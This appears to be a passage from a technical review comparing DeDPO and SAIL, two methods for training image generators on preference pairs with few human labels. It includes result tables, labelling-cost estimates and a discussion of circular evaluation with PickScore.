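| Machine-labelled pairs | Naive mixing | DeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| 8,800 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| 38,800 | 21.70 | 21.96 |
| 98,800 | 21.69 | 21.89 |

DeDPO scored higher than naive mixing throughout, but using 26 times as many machine labels brought no lasting gain. Adding human labels in proportion didn't help either. DeDPO scored 21.87 with 25,000 human and 75,000 machine labels, compared with 21.91 with the smallest set.

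The quality of the pairs explains part of this. The team first ranked the pairs with PickScore, as in FiFA, and took the best 5,000, so a larger set includes more near-ties. Adding these lower-ranked pairs made even all-human training worse. The test therefore can't show how adding machine-labeled pairs as good as the first 5,000 would affect training.

The results suggest that, at this scale, choosing better pairs is more worthwhile than buying more human labels. Increasing the number of human labels from 1,250 to 25,000 would raise the labeling cost from $150 to $3,000, at $0.12 each, without improving the score. Choosing better pairs takes no human time if a reward model already exists.

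### The test without PickScore

Pham and colleagues used PickScore both to rank the training pairs and to evaluate the results, which makes the evaluation partly circular. They reply that PickScore never chose the preferred image in a pair, that the test prompts were new, and that every method trained on the same selected pairs. These points largely address the problem for the comparison between DeDPO and naive mixing, but they don't establish that DeDPO needs few human labels in general, because selected pairs tend to be clear ones, on which a VLM's labels are more likely to match people's.

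They therefore repeated the experiment with 5,000 pairs drawn at random from Pick-a-Pic. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt-Σ, a generator built on a transformer, the type of network behind most newer image generators. The ImageReward columns show how often each version came first, in percent:

| Training labels | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | PixArt-Σ, PickScore | PixArt-Σ, ImageReward |
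|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.67 | 19.1 | 22.34 | 19.0 |
| Naive mixing | 21.69 | 23.1 | 22.57 | 22.2 |
| DeDPO | 21.75 | 28.7 | 22.58 | 28.7 |
| 5,000 human | 21.75 | 29.1 | 22.67 | 30.1 |

DeDPO's PickScore lead over naive mixing shrank from 0.20 to 0.06 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and was only 0.01 for PixArt-Σ. But on ImageReward, DeDPO closed 92 percent of the gap to all-human training for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 82 percent for PixArt-Σ. These results are better evidence for the method than the main ones, because neither the choice of pairs nor the labels depended on a reward model.

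All three generators in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and 5,000 pairs is a small set. Newer generators make subtler mistakes, and a VLM may agree with people less often about them. The correction would then depend more on the human labels, and a team would need more of them.

### SAIL: the generator as its own labeller

*SAIL*, published at ICLR in 2026, goes further in one respect and uses no outside labeller at all. It begins with 50,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic, or 6 percent of the dataset, and trains the generator on them with Diffusion-DPO. The generator then improves itself in rounds:

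1. It makes eight images for each of 10,000 to 20,000 new prompts.
2. The software scores every image by how much better the current generator removes noise from it than the original generator does. This is the score implied by the DPO loss, averaged over ten random draws of noise.
3. The best and worst of the eight images become a preference pair.
4. The generator trains on these pairs, mixed with some of the original human-labelled ones.

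The table shows the results on Pick-a-Pic prompts after three rounds for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two for SDXL:

| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.62 | −0.01 | 22.13 | 0.69 |
| 50,000 human-labelled pairs | 20.80 | 0.07 | 22.40 | 0.87 |
| The same pairs with SAIL | 21.00 | 0.23 | 22.51 | 0.98 |
| Diffusion-DPO on about 850,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.07 | 0.21 | 22.59 | 0.93 |

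SAIL roughly matched training on the full dataset. For both generators, it scored higher than full-dataset training on ImageReward and lower on PickScore, so the paper's statement that it consistently outperforms other methods is too strong. There was no human evaluation. At $0.12 each, the 50,000 seed labels would cost $6,000, compared with about $102,000 for the full set and $150 for the 1,250 labels in *DeDPO*.

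The generator can't learn new human preferences this way, because it scores images using only what it learned from the seed pairs. It can apply the preferences it has learned to new prompts and to images that show its current mistakes, which probably explains the gain. Later rounds also seem to help more when the generator starts with more human labels. Two rounds raised ImageReward by 0.22 when *SAIL* started from all of Pick-a-Pic, compared with 0.10 when it started from 50,000 pairs, although the new prompts came from different sources.

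The human-labelled pairs remain important after the first stage. Without them, PickScore fell from 20.89 after the first round to 20.86 after the second, while with them it rose to 20.95. Without them, images from different seeds also began to look alike, and the generator became overconfident, with preference scores above 90 percent, and less accurate at telling which image people would prefer. Even with the human pairs, progress eventually stopped, and a fourth round slightly lowered both PickScore and ImageReward on PartiPrompts.

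DeDPO's correction works poorly when the generator labels its own pairs, because the correction assumes that the labeller makes the same kinds of mistakes on the human-labelled pairs as on the others. If the generator has already learned the human labels in training, its labels might match people's on 99 percent of those pairs but on only 70 percent of new ones. The bracketed term in the loss would then correct almost nothing, and the mistakes on the new pairs would stay in the training data. The same problem would arise with the relabelled pairs in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, where the generator had also trained on the human labels it would be checked against.

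The PickScores in *DeDPO* are consistent with this. The correction added 0.05 when Stable Diffusion 1.5 labelled its own pairs, 0.20 with the VLM's labels and 0.44 with CLIP's. The HPSv2 scores fit less well, since DeDPO scored higher with self-labelled pairs (27.92) than with the VLM's labels (27.80).

In principle, a team can avoid the problem by training the labeller on half of its human labels and correcting the machine labels with the other half. With 1,250 human labels, each half has only 625, and Pham and colleagues report that splitting makes both the labeller and the trained generator significantly worse. If the labeller is a VLM that never saw the human labels, the team can use all 1,250 for the correction.
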